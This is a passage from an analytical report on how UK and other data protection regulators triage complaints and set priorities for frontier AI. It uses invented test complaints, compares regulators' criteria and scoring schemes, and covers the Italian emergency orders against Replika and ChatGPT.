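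A complainant who disagrees can ask for a review and send more information, including further details of the harm. A reviewing officer replies within 30 calendar days. After that, only the narrow routes to a tribunal or the High Court remain.

### Three invented complaints

The criteria are easier to judge with some cases to try them on.

A warehouse worker asks a former employer for his personnel file. It arrives nine days late, complete and with an apology.

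A teacher types her name into a chatbot, and it falsely replies that she was convicted of theft. She writes to the developer, which offers to stop the chatbot from answering questions about her.

A man emails a friend about his depression. The friend uses an AI agent that reads the whole mailbox, and the man finds out when the agent replies with a summary of his message. He has no account with the agent's developer and never agreed to anything.

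The table applies the ICO's questions to each of them. The ICO has published no weights for these questions, so another reader could fill in some of the boxes differently.

| ICO's question | Late reply | False conviction | Agent in the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a high level of harm? | No | Only with serious consequences, such as a lost job | Not on these facts |
| Does it significantly affect anyone, such as a child or someone who needs extra support? | No | Possibly | Possibly, given his illness |
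| Does it have a significant adverse impact on many people? | No | Hard to show | Many people, unknown impact |
| Could a closer look bring wide improvement? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Did people have to provide their data? | Probably, as employees | Unclear | Unclear |
| Is it a strategic priority? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it in the public interest, for instance because it is new or high-profile? | No | Yes, but no longer new | Yes |
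| Is it already known and being addressed? | No | Arguably | Probably not |
| Is the organisation taking adequate steps? | Yes | Disputed | Not yet |
| Does it seem to have complied with the law? | No | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Has it already put things right? | Yes | For her, perhaps | No |

The ICO now expects to record and close complaints like the one about the late reply. The case closely resembles one of the ICO's examples of low harm, in which an employer replies two days late, leaves out a document and then supplies it. If the delay had made the worker miss a deadline for claiming compensation, the harm could have been moderate or high. If he needed a missing document for an employment tribunal, the ICO would usually point him to the court process for getting it. He may never get an official statement that his employer broke the law, even though it did.

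The teacher's complaint is harder to rate. The nearest example is the false conviction in the employee's record, where the rating depends on who saw the mistake, how soon the organisation corrected it and what it led to. The teacher can show what the chatbot told her, but she can't know whether it has told parents or her head teacher the same thing. The developer might be able to check its logs, if it still has them. The ICO would have to make enquiries to get the logs, and whether it does so depends partly on the harm she can already show. If a school had withdrawn a job offer and given the chatbot's answer as the reason, she would have a good case for a high harm rating.

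Many complaints about frontier AI are hard to sort because the harm is often small for each person but affects a great many people. The ICO asks whether a substantial number have suffered a *significant* adverse impact. A slight loss of privacy for ten million people doesn't clearly fit anywhere on that scale, though the ICO might still look more closely if a change by the developer would benefit them all.

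The complaint's timing also hurts the teacher's chances of a closer look. In 2023 a chatbot inventing a conviction was new, and an officer could have picked out the complaint for that reason alone. By 2026 data protection authorities had known about such errors for years. In the first months of that year, the ICO was also in talks with developers of large AI models about concerns that remained after their written answers to its questions. If those talks cover false statements about people, an officer could treat the teacher's problem as known and already being dealt with. An early report of a fault therefore has a better chance of a closer look than a later one, unless the ICO has done nothing about the fault in the meantime.

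An officer who accepts a block on the teacher's name as putting things right would have another reason not to look closer.

The mailbox complaint is novel, and it falls under "AI and Biometrics", one of the ICO's three priority causes. Everyone who writes to a user of the agent is in the same position, so a closer look could benefit many people. But the man's own harm is mostly unease, which is low on the ICO's scale. He may also struggle to say whom he is complaining about. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it probably doesn't cover his friend, and the developer may reply that it only acts on its users' instructions. An officer could reasonably either log this complaint or pass it on for a closer look.

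The ICO's question about whether people had to provide their data doesn't quite fit either AI complaint. The ICO's example is an essential service with no practical alternative, and nobody has to use a chatbot. But neither the teacher nor the man chose to give the developer anything, so they had less choice than a customer has.

AI complaints generally do well on the questions about the ICO's own plans and the wider public, but badly on the questions about what happened to the complainant. The reverse is true for the survivor whose address the charity disclosed. Her case doesn't involve a new technology and may teach the ICO little, but it would get attention because of what happened to her. An AI complaint with a clear victim, such as a child or someone who lost a job, should do well on both sets of questions.

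### Counting complaints about the same organisation

The ICO says that a complaint it only records can still be useful as part of a pattern. It counts complaints about each organisation, and when the count is high enough, staff review what they know about that organisation. In the 2025 consultation, the ICO suggested a trigger of six complaints in two months, or a 50% increase on the month before. In the version published on 28 July 2026, it set the trigger at 12 complaints in one month, according to MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026).

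The final threshold is four times the rate first suggested, which was six complaints in two months, or an average of three a month. An organisation that drew 11 complaints every month would collect 132 in a year without triggering a review. Some respondents had warned of this, and that companies might manage their complaints to stay just under the threshold. According to the ICO's *The proposed 'threshold approach'*, 54% of respondents supported its plans for using information from complaints and 32% opposed them.

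Reaching 12 does not automatically lead to action. If the ICO sees little evidence of a systemic problem, it does nothing more. If it does see one, it normally starts by discussing the recurring issues with the organisation, and it won't necessarily reopen the individual complaints. The teacher could therefore help trigger a review of the developer and still get nothing herself.

The ICO planned to use the same threshold for organisations of every size. A company whose chatbot has millions of British users could easily get 12 complaints in an ordinary month, which would be weak evidence of how well it behaves. A start-up with a few thousand users and a badly designed companion app for teenagers might never reach the threshold. The ICO was looking for ways to avoid overlooking small organisations, and a single complaint about a child could still lead to a closer look under the ordinary criteria.

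A count by organisation can also miss a fault in a model that many companies use. Suppose ten banks and shops run customer service chatbots on the same model, the model mixes up customers' details, and each company draws nine complaints in a month. The ICO has 90 complaints about one defect, but no company has reached 12. Staff would have to notice for themselves that the complaints were similar. The ICO also proposed to watch whole sectors, but banks and shops belong to different sectors.

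The ICO probably could not find all its AI complaints. In July 2024 someone asked it for the complaints from the previous five years that involved AI, and the ICO (2024) refused on grounds of cost. Its case officers recorded which part of the law a complaint was about, but not whether AI was involved, so someone would have had to open every file. At 30 seconds each, checking the 39,721 complaints from 2023/24 alone would have taken more than 330 hours, while the legal limit for such requests was 18 hours.

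### What the ICO has automated

The ICO uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, through Microsoft's cloud service, to turn emailed complaints and queries into case files, according to *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation*, its public record of the tool. The model extracts details such as names and organisations and enters them in the right fields. Complaints sent through the web form are already divided into fields, so they don't need a language model.

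Staff used to sort cases by hand, which took 12 to 15 minutes a case and the equivalent of nine and a half full-time employees. The ICO was creating about 6,340 cases a month, including queries and freedom of information matters, and expects automation to handle at least 90% of them. The saving is equivalent to less than 1% of the ICO's staff.

A case officer checks each new file and makes every later decision, including the case's priority and outcome. This limits the damage a mistake by the tool can do, though errors in a file could still affect the count of complaints. The tool matches organisations by spelling, using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another. That works for a misspelt "Barclays", but it would not connect a complaint about "ChatGPT" with OpenAI, because the two names are spelt so differently. When the tool finds no match,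 it leaves the organisation blank and alerts a case officer, so the count of complaints against an AI company may depend on someone filling in the right name.

The ICO's *Registration Inbox AI* describes a slightly more autonomous tool, which sorts emails about the annual fee that organisations pay the ICO and replies automatically in certain cases. A wrong answer matters less here because the emails are routine questions about registration, not complaints.

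The ICO could go further and have a model suggest a level of harm or group similar complaints. Grouping looks safer, because it could reveal the 90 complaints about one model without deciding anything about a particular person. A suggested harm rating might favour people who describe their distress fluently, or who had a chatbot describe it for them, and a busy officer might accept the rating without checking it.

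### How other authorities sort complaints

Small offices can use a simpler system. The Isle of Man's data protection office had only five staff when it introduced a red, amber and green rating for complaints and breaches, according to Manx Radio's *Isle of Man's information watchdog outlines case volumes, enforcement activity*. Staff shortages and changes of leadership had already forced it to put higher-risk complaints first. Five colleagues can presumably settle a doubtful amber rating by talking it over, which is impossible at an office that receives thousands of complaints a month.

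The Litigation Chamber, which decides disputes for Belgium's data protection authority, has had a written policy since June 2021 on closing complaints without further action. It can close a complaint on technical grounds, for instance because there is too little evidence for a decision, or on grounds of expediency, when the authority could pursue the complaint but does not think the effort worthwhile. To judge expediency, the chamber asks whether the matter has a high impact on society or on the complainant. If not, it weighs the personal impact against how efficiently it could deal with the case. The complainant can appeal to the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal.

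The Belgian authority asks much the same questions as the ICO, but the teacher would learn from its letter whether it thought her evidence too thin, in which case she could look for more, or believed her and had other priorities. The ICO's "recorded for information purposes" can mean either, so she would have to rely on the officer's reasons.

Ireland tries to settle complaints. Under section 109 of its Data Protection Act 2018, the DPC can help the two sides settle if it thinks they are reasonably likely to reach an amicable resolution in a reasonable time. If they do, the law treats the complaint as withdrawn. This suits the late personnel file well, because the worker mainly wants his file. It works less well for a chatbot's false statement, because the developer can satisfy the teacher by blocking her name, and the DPC then has no complaint obliging it to ask why the model invented a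 conviction. The DPC could still open its own investigation if it had the staff.

Australia's regulator has more freedom to decline complaints. Section 41 of the Privacy Act 1988 lets it decline to investigate a complaint that lacks substance, comes more than a year after the person learned of the problem, or does not warrant investigation given all the circumstances. The last ground would cover most of the reasons on the ICO's list. If British law had contained a similar clause, the ICO would have faced much less argument in 2026.

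### The "digital bin" argument

The ICO received 81 responses to its consultation. According to its *The proposed framework document, criteria and how we'll assess harm*, almost half of the respondents agreed with the criteria and just under half disagreed. Critics complained that the terms "high level of harm" and "substantial number" were unclear. Some wanted automatic triggers, so that a breach involving health data, for example, would always get a closer look.

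The ICO refused, because it receives complaints about every sector of the economy and thought fixed triggers too rigid. It reworded the criteria, added detail to its examples of harm, and promised an external audit. But the *Proposed data protection complaint handling framework*, the draft from August 2025, had listed examples of complaints that the ICO would probably only record. The version in force in June 2026 had no such list, although several respondents had asked for more such examples.

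Vague criteria are useful because they can cover cases nobody foresaw. A rule written in 2020 with numerical triggers would be unlikely to cover an AI agent that reads other people's mail, whereas the criterion "new or high-profile" covers it without redrafting. But vague criteria also let two officers treat the same complaint differently, and the complainant can't easily show that either was wrong.

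The campaigners at Open Rights Group object to some of the criteria. Their *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO's approach* calls the question about strategic priorities "extra-legal", because the law gives people a remedy for infringements of their own rights whether or not the case suits the regulator's plans. This criticism has some force, and it is awkward for anyone who wants more action on AI, since the strategic priorities are among the main reasons an AI complaint gets more attention. The group also argues that the threshold lets companies break the law until enough people complain, by which time the bad practice has become a habit.

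In *Cause for complaint*, the Cambridge law professor David Erdos (2025) doubted that there was a flood of complaints to justify the change. He argued that numbers had been broadly stable since the GDPR took effect and had lately risen only modestly, while the ICO's enforcement had dropped sharply. The figures supported him at the time, with 41,661 complaints in 2018/19 and only slightly more in 2024/25. Complaints surged the following year, so that part of his argument is now out of date, but his point about enforcement does not depend on complaint numbers.

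Duncan McCann of Good Law Project, a British campaign group that often goes to court, gave the harshest description, saying the ICO would "chuck your complaint in a digital bin" unless the harm was serious and ongoing. Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) claims that the ICO shelves every complaint of low or moderate harm. This overstates the ICO's published criteria. Harm is only one of several, and a complaint of moderate harm can get a closer look on other grounds. The group's figures, nearly 40,000 complaints and two fines "last year", also look out of date. Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues report in *The ICO at a turning point* that the ICO received almost twice that many complaints in 2025/26 and issued eight fines under the UK GDPR.

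Critics are right that a great many complaints will go no further than the first reading. Nobody outside the ICO can say how many. Its impact assessment gives no estimate, and the number of cases closed with only advice in earlier years is a poor guide, because an officer may have made enquiries before closing them. The ICO has also conceded that at busy times even some high-harm complaints may have to wait or go through further sorting.

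The legal challenge centres on what counts as an investigation. In *Proposed claim for judicial review* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya asked the ICO, on behalf of Jim Killock of Open Rights Group, to withdraw or revise the framework. The firm accepts that the ICO can choose how far to investigate but denies that it can choose not to investigate at all. It argues that triage is not an investigation because it puts complaints in order without assessing facts to see whether someone broke the law. It also cites the ICO's own description of the process, in which an officer "weighs up the facts" only after a complaint has passed the first sorting.

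Killock's lawyers read *Delo* as requiring at least a view on whether an infringement is likely, so logging a complaint because the harm is low, with no view on the law, would not be enough. The judgment may not require this, because the court held that such a view was sufficient, not that every complainant must get one. It also approved of closing a complaint while using it in a wider investigation of an industry. The ICO's difficulty is that a logged complaint may lead to neither a view nor a wider investigation.

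The letter also raises the practical objection that people who complain early may do worse, because their harm has not yet had time to become lasting. A teacher who complains on the day she finds the false conviction has less harm to show than one who waits until she has lost a job because of it.

The ICO replied that its initial screening does count as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources, according to Good Law Project. The second claim is rather strong, because the Upper Tribunal in *Smith* kept the final say on which steps are appropriate. An ICO spokesperson told the press that complaints were at a record high and that the office had to concentrate on those with the greatest risk of harm, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*.

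In mid-June 2026 the two groups had not yet sued. Good Law Project said it would watch how the ICO handled complaints over the following months and go to court if the office used the framework to ignore valid ones. Six weeks later the ICO published the updated framework, which still allows staff to log complaints without further inquiries. Boguslawski and Figueiredo (2026) concluded in *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* that the ICO had become less likely to investigate a complaint.

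## How planned work is chosen, and where frontier AI ranks

Regulators use the staff time left over after handling complaints to look for problems themselves. Most authorities decide in advance which problems to look for and publish their choices as a strategy or a list of priorities. Most of these lists now include AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean frontier AI is a priority, because "AI" also covers facial recognition, recruitment software and the algorithms that check welfare claims.

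### The theory and its known failure

Most priority lists follow some version of risk-based regulation, the idea that a regulator should focus its effort where harm is most likely and most severe instead of checking everyone equally. In the simplest version, the regulator multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and starts with the highest score. Financial and environmental regulators used such scores long before data protection authorities did.

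Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor and former British police detective, gave the approach its best-known slogan in *The Regulatory Craft* (2000): "pick important problems and fix them". He wanted agencies to organise part of their work around particular harms rather than incoming cases. Staff would define the harm precisely, decide how to measure it, try a remedy, check whether the harm had fallen, then close the project. "Chatbots that invent criminal records for real people" would be a specific enough problem for such a project, while "AI" would be far too broad.

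In *The Character of Harms* (2008), Sparrow discussed harms that victims rarely notice or report. An agency's figures for these harms mostly reflect how hard it has looked for them. If it takes a low count to mean a low risk, it looks less, and the count stays low. Sparrow's solution was to measure the harms directly, for instance by inspecting a random sample.

Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, law professors at the London School of Economics, made a related criticism in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010). Scoring systems tend to favour familiar risks over new ones because the scores rely on data from past cases. Black and Baldwin thought regulators should also consider how companies behave and whether their own regulatory tools work, and should revise the whole scheme as conditions change.

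Frontier AI is badly exposed to this failure. Few people can tell whether a developer trained on their old posts, so few complain. In 2024 the ICO could not find the AI complaints it had received. An authority that scored risks from its own files would keep finding late replies to access requests, because those are the cases in its files.

### The ICO's causes and tests

The ICO chooses topics by judgement, without scoring them. *Our purpose, strategic enduring objectives, values and causes* lists the three "causes" its Executive Team agreed on: children's privacy, AI and biometrics, and online tracking. (Biometric technologies identify people by physical traits such as the face.) For children's privacy, the team chose to focus on social media, video and mobile games because so many children use these services and share so much information with them. Its reasons for choosing AI were that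 the technology is spreading rapidly, that it poses novel risks, and that developers and users need to know how the law applies.

In June 2025 the office narrowed the AI cause further. The ICO's *Where we will focus*, a chapter of its AI and biometrics strategy, sets three tests. A topic must matter a great deal to the people affected, the public must be clearly worried about it, and clearer rules must be able to make a difference quickly. Three situations passed:

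- the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks
- automated decisions in recruitment and public services
- facial recognition by the police.

The ICO's strategy, *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, addresses frontier AI developers separately but gives less weight to AI agents. Its introduction treats agents as an emerging risk that the office will watch.

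Only the first of the three tests is about the size of the harm. The ICO relied on surveys for the second, in which 58% of people felt uncomfortable about developers training models on their personal information and 26% of generative AI users named data protection as a concern. Unlike case files, surveys can pick up worries that have produced no complaints, but they miss risks that people haven't heard of. For example, few members of the public would have told a pollster about prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI agent will read), which Spain's authority warned about in February 2026.

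The third test suits an office with few staff, because one piece of guidance can reach thousands of companies. It also leads the office to favour problems that guidance can solve, where companies want to comply but don't know how.

An earlier plan shows how quickly such choices can go out of date. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner sets out focus on empowering people through information* (July 2022) announced three-year priorities that included children's privacy, discrimination by AI, algorithms in the benefits system and predatory marketing calls. ChatGPT came out four months later. The ICO had chosen AI as a subject, but it had in mind software that makes decisions about people, which was the AI people were arguing about at the time.

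According to its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), the ICO had begun supervisory engagement (questioning developers without opening a formal investigation) with 11 major developers of foundation models by March 2026. It had also published a report on agents and commissioned research into the types, scale and severity of harm at each stage of a model's life. This research is close to what Sparrow recommended, since it doesn't depend on complaints. In October, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported that ten developers had changed their data practices.

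The three causes rank equally on paper but have led to very different work. According to the ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q3 2025/26*, in the last quarter of 2025 staff developed a programme to monitor age checks on 17 high-risk platforms and another for ten mobile games. They also finished retesting the cookie banners of Britain's 1,000 most visited websites, 99% of which now passed. The AI entry for that quarter lists only the report on agents and a statement about bias in police facial recognition. In the next quarter, the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million and the owner of the image site Imgur £247,590 over children's data. Its AI work that quarter was discussion of developers' written answers and draft guidance on automated decisions. It was also formally investigating the chatbot Grok.

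There are practical reasons for the difference. Software can check a thousand cookie banners for a "reject" button, but no comparable test shows whether a company trained a model lawfully. The ICO has also had a children's code to enforce for years, while its code of practice on AI was still unpublished in July 2026. The quarterly updates list what the ICO produced for each cause, but not staff numbers or budgets, so outsiders can't compare the effort spent on each.

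That July, the ICO consulted on a draft strategy for 2026 to 2028. Wiggin's *Information Commissioner’s Office launches consultation on corporate strategy* lists four proposed priorities: children, trust and transparency in AI, responsible use of data by public services, and cyber resilience. Online tracking is no longer among them, perhaps because the cookie project had largely succeeded. According to Slaughter and May's *Summer data protection forecast*, the ICO wrote that pressure on resources required "difficult choices and important trade-offs", and that it would keep some capacity for unexpected risks. Such capacity would have been useful in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The Information Commission inherited the plan when it took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026.

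### The Dutch and French plans

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has chosen mass surveillance, AI and digital resilience as its themes for two years, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a newsletter for privacy professionals. For 2026, the authority planned guidance on responsible AI use. It also mentioned enforcement, but in connection with tracking technology.

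Since 2023 the Dutch authority has also had a separate department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The government planned to give it €1 million in the first year, rising to €3.6 million by 2026. Earmarked money like this is harder to move to handling complaints. The department also regularly publishes a survey of AI risks in the Netherlands, so some of its staff look for new problems whether or not anyone has complained.

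France's data protection authority, the CNIL, named AI first among four priorities in its strategic plan for 2025–2028. The others are children, cybersecurity, and everyday digital services such as mobile apps and digital identity. It had set up a five-person AI unit in January 2023. But the CNIL also chooses inspection themes each year, and those for 2025 were mobile apps, the cybersecurity of local authorities, data in the prison service, and the right to erasure. An inspection of an AI developer that year would have had to start from something else, such as a complaint or a press report.

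Elsewhere in Europe, frontier AI ranks lower. Sweden's authority made AI one of its three subjects for 2026, but only AI in the public sector, which leaves out the companies that build the models. Pliauškaitė's summary of the Czech authority's plan includes debtor registers and evaluation surveys, but not AI.

### Brazil's scores

Brazil's National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) publishes the calculations it uses to choose its planned work. Its technical note on priorities for 2026 and 2027 describes four stages of selection (ANPD, 2025).

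First, each unit of the agency nominates topics and marks them 5, 3 or 1 for the probability of harm, its severity, and how current the topic is. Multiplying the three marks gives a score of up to 125. The units nominated 16 topics, and seven got full marks: AI, children's data, data in the public sector, biometrics, connected devices, the standard contract clauses for sending data abroad, and "Web3", meaning services built on blockchains. Because these seven tied, the scores don't help much in choosing between them. The technology unit had nominated Web3 alone, and the only action it suggested was internal study.

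The scoring also has mistakes. One topic with marks of 5, 3 and 5 has a printed total of 100 instead of 75, and another with marks of 3, 3 and 3 has 75 instead of 27. Some units gave marks of 2 and 4, which the scale didn't allow. None of these errors changed AI's score.

The mark for currency is a more serious weakness because it penalises foresight. A topic that was already current in 2025 got 5, one likely to become current in 2026 got 3, and one likely to do so in 2027 got 1. A severe and probable harm that staff expected in 2027 could therefore score no more than 25 out of 125, even though the plan runs to the end of that year. The formula also leaves out how likely the agency is to succeed and how much work that would take.

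In the second stage the agency looked at complaints and breach reports from July 2023 to July 2025. These pointed to banks, data aggregators, telecoms companies, public bodies and apartment blocks, many of which now control entry with biometric systems. They did not point to AI, although chatbots were in mass use throughout those two years. This is a clear example of what Black and Baldwin describe. In the third stage the agency compared the topics with its strategic plan and its agenda for new rules, and in the fourth it asked which topics from the previous plan needed more work. The table follows five topics through the process.

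| Topic | Score | In complaints record | On rule-making agenda | Earlier work to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector data | 125 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own theme |
| AI | 125 | No | Yes | Yes | Theme shared with emerging technologies |
| Health data | 100 | No | Yes | No | Part of the theme on people's rights |
| Web3 | 125 | No | No | No | No theme of its own |
| Telecoms | Not nominated | Yes | No | No | Left out |

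The later stages made up for AI's complaints record, and they ruled out Web3 despite its perfect score. They would probably also rule out any really new hazard, because it would have no complaints, no place on the rule-making agenda and no earlier cases. Passing over Web3 may have been sensible, but passing over the next topic with that profile might be a mistake.

The agency proposed 110 enforcement activities over the two years. Of these, 40 concern people's rights, 30 children, 20 the public sector, and 20 AI and emerging technologies, so at most 18% concern AI. An "activity" can be a new case or an important step in an existing one, such as an interim analysis or a decision on an appeal. A single long case against an AI developer could therefore account for several of the 20. Under the proposed timetable, the children's cases were due by the end of 2026 and the first half of the AI activities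 by the middle of 2027.

The new target raises the monthly rate of activities by roughly 4%, from 4.4 to about 4.6. The ANPD called the total a 25% increase on the previous cycle's 88 activities, but those took 20 months and the new target covers 24. The agency was hoping for temporary staff and new software to help it meet the target.

The draft had put particular emphasis on generative AI, which produces text and images. In *Voto nº 16/2025/DIR-LC/CD*, Coutinho (2025), the director who reviewed the draft, widened this to AI systems in general because she found that the narrower focus did not match the agency's earlier work, which included cases on facial recognition and recommendation systems. Past cases thus shaped the plan through a director's judgement, without any score. The change is reasonable, since those systems also affect millions of people, but the agency could now meet its whole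 AI target without examining a chatbot. The map received final approval that December, according to MLex's *ANPD approves Priority Topics Map for 2026–27* (2025).

However, a theme's title is a poor guide to the work done under it. In the 2024–2025 plan, the AI theme was about facial recognition, and the agency handled the training of generative AI under the theme of people's rights. The agency may also open proceedings on any subject, whether or not it is in the plan, and these can lead to penalties.

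### A worked example

A regulator could build a score that includes what Brazil's leaves out:

score = probability of harm × people affected × severity × chance that action works ÷ staff hours

In two invented cases, each with a severity of 1, the score is the number of people the regulator can expect to protect per hour of work.

In the first case, a bank is failing to answer access requests from 2,000 customers. The harm is certain, the regulator has a 90% chance of putting it right, and the case takes 300 hours:

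1 × 2,000 × 1 × 0.9 ÷ 300 = 6

In the second, a chatbot with 5 million users may leak their conversations. An investigation would take 10,000 hours and have a 20% chance of preventing the leak. Nobody knows the probability of a leak, so call it *p*:

*p* × 5,000,000 × 1 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000 = 100*p*

The bank should come first if *p* is below 6%, and the chatbot should come first if it is above. At 1% the chatbot scores 1, and at 20% it scores 20. Leaking conversations about illness or marriage is arguably worse than a bank failing to reply promptly, and if the regulator gives the leak a severity of 3, the threshold falls to 2%.

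Past cases can be consistent with either order. Suppose the regulator has watched ten similar chatbots for three years and seen no such leak. By the usual 95% standard, those 30 chatbot-years are compatible with a yearly risk of anything up to about 10%. Entering zero for *p* would drop the chatbot off the list even though the evidence doesn't rule out a risk that high.

Finding out more about *p* before choosing can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose the regulator thinks *p* has a three-in-four chance of being 1% and a one-in-four chance of being 20%. The average is 5.75%, so the chatbot scores 5.75, just below the bank. The regulator has 10,200 hours available and knows of plenty of companies like the bank. If it follows the ranking and spends all its time on them, it protects 61,200 people.

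Instead, it could first spend 200 hours asking the chatbot's developer for security tests and records of past incidents. If the answers show that *p* is 20%, it investigates the chatbot and can expect to protect 200,000 people. If they show that *p* is 1%, it spends its remaining 10,000 hours on the banks and protects 60,000. Weighted by the odds of each result, the average is 95,000 people. The 200 hours of questions therefore protect an additional 33,800 people, or 169 per hour, compared with 6 per hour spent on the banks.

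Real answers would be less conclusive, and a developer has an incentive to give reassuring ones. The questions would still be worth asking if they exposed only one in 25 dangerous chatbots, provided they raised no false alarms. But this result depends on the regulator being free to investigate afterwards. An office that could never spare the 10,000 hours would gain nothing by learning that *p* was 20%, unless the questions alone led the developer to fix the problem.

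The score also doesn't account for the legal pressure that complaints put on an authority to act. Some of the bank's customers have probably complained, but nobody can complain yet about a leak that hasn't happened, so a real authority might start with the bank regardless of the scores.

### Politics, growth and publicity

Regulators may choose their work less by this reasoning than by what ministers want or what is in the news, and there is some evidence of this in Britain. The ICO has a legal duty to consider economic growth. In January 2026 two cabinet ministers asked it to produce, by the end of May, a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and the ICO replied on 29 May (ICO 2026). Its three areas of focus for the coming year were a code of practice on AI, guidance on agents, and support for consumers. In *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, Linkomies describes an office "faced with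 achieving the goals of the growth agenda".

The letter can't have put AI on the list, because the ICO had already named discrimination by AI as a priority in 2022 and foundation models in June 2025, months before the ministers wrote. The ministers more likely influenced the kind of work the ICO plans. All three areas in its reply consist of rules, advice or support, not investigations. The ICO might well have chosen the same work without the letter, since guidance is cheap and companies had been asking for it.

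Ministers also have a say in who runs the regulator. Bishop and colleagues explain that the Secretary of State appoints non-executive directors to the Information Commission's board, and that the new structure could change how the Commission sets priorities. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport promises in its announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), that the Commission will keep its independence, but the board is too new for anyone to judge its effects.

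Regulators openly consider publicity when they choose planned work. The ANPD told its staff that they could judge how current a topic was from press coverage, seminars and bills in parliament, and the ICO asks whether public concern is clear. There is some sense in this, because a newspaper may report a new harm long before a regulator receives enough complaints to see a pattern. But relying on publicity favours visible harms, such as fake nude images, over less visible ones, such as the reuse of old medical posts.

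Political influence can also be entirely proper, since an agency that kept to its scores and ignored a new law would be failing at its job. In September 2025 Brazil enacted a law on children's safety online and put the ANPD in charge of enforcing it. Coutinho treated this as "new and urgent facts", the legal ground for changing the priorities, and rewrote the children's theme to match the law.

John Edwards gave the ICO's answer in his February 2026 speech, after 70 civil liberties groups, academics and lawyers had asked MPs to investigate what they called a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. Edwards pointed out that some people wanted more work on complaints, others an investigation of every breach report, and others more guidance for business. No allocation could satisfy them all, and Decision Marketing quotes him as saying that "we have increasingly made those choices transparent". The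 ICO also argues that growth and protection don't conflict, because people won't use AI they don't trust. That argument is weaker for harms the public doesn't notice, since trust can stay high while they continue.

Edwards's claim about transparency is partly right. The ICO publishes its causes, its tests and the survey results behind them, which is more than many authorities do. But it gives reasons only for the three causes it chose, not for the ones it passed over. Brazil's note lists all 30 topics the agency considered and the marks each unit gave them, so a reader who thinks Web3 or telecoms should have been a theme can see where it scored too low and check the multiplication.

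## Emergency orders and fines against chatbots

Newspaper reports, rather than a list of priorities, prompted the first bans on chatbots. Within eight weeks in early 2023, Italy's Garante used emergency orders to stop two chatbots from processing the data of people in Italy. An emergency order is a temporary ban or restriction that an authority imposes before it has finished investigating. Every EU authority can issue such orders, but few have done so against AI companies.

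### Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka, a company in San Francisco. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante describes the case in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that closed it. After reading press reports about the service, Garante staff made some preliminary checks and found that nothing kept children out and that some of the chatbot's replies were unsuitable for them. On 2 February 2023 the Garante's president ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

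Luka blocked access from Italy. It asked the Garante on 31 March and again on 26 April to lift the order, attended a hearing on 31 May, and offered in June to keep sexual conversations out of any Italian version. On 22 June, after 140 days, the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to show people an updated privacy policy before they registered, ask for a date of birth on every registration page, and stop rejected minors from entering another date. It also had to make it easy for users to exercise their rights, and submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

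Luka answered in July that it had done all this. A child who gave their real age would have to wait 24 hours before trying a different one. In April 2025 the Garante ruled that the age checks still fell short, that Luka had not properly set out its legal grounds, and that the privacy policy was inadequate. The Garante's testers could mark a conversation as inappropriate but could not tell whether this had any effect. The fine was €5 million, according to the Garante's press notice *AI*; the published decision leaves out the amount. Luka appealed.

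The Garante left the question of whether Luka had trained its model lawfully to a separate inquiry, so work on the part of the case most specific to AI was only starting after 26 months.

### ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante learned of this from the press, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante's president signed another emergency order ten days after the fault.

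The breach had brought ChatGPT to the Garante's attention, but the Garante was more concerned about how OpenAI used personal data, what ChatGPT said about people, and who could use it. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13. The Garante had also raised the failure to inform people properly and the lack of age checks in the Replika case eight weeks earlier.

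Wery (2023), writing in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* the day after the order appeared, called it rushed and poorly reasoned and said it overlooked the main questions that AI raises under the GDPR. The first two criticisms are fair, but they apply to almost any emergency order, which is meant to stop a possible harm before anyone has worked out all the law. The third is less fair, because the Garante had asked what legal ground OpenAI had for training on personal data, a question the EDPB was still working on at the end of 2024.

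On 11 April the Garante's board agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training and let users and non-users object. It had to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer use its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and it had to ask users their age. The other two conditions were a plan for stronger age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media.

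OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven measures, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. Some of the measures were modest. The age check relied on the date of birth a user typed in. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements and offered a form in the meantime. A year later, noyb's complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth showed that the problem remained.

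The Garante's order changed a very widely used product. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with the privacy notice, the right to opt out of training and the age check, all within weeks. This seems right, because OpenAI answered the Garante's conditions point by point in its letter of 28 April.

### Why an emergency order is cheap to impose

The Garante could act in ten days because an emergency order takes little work at the start:

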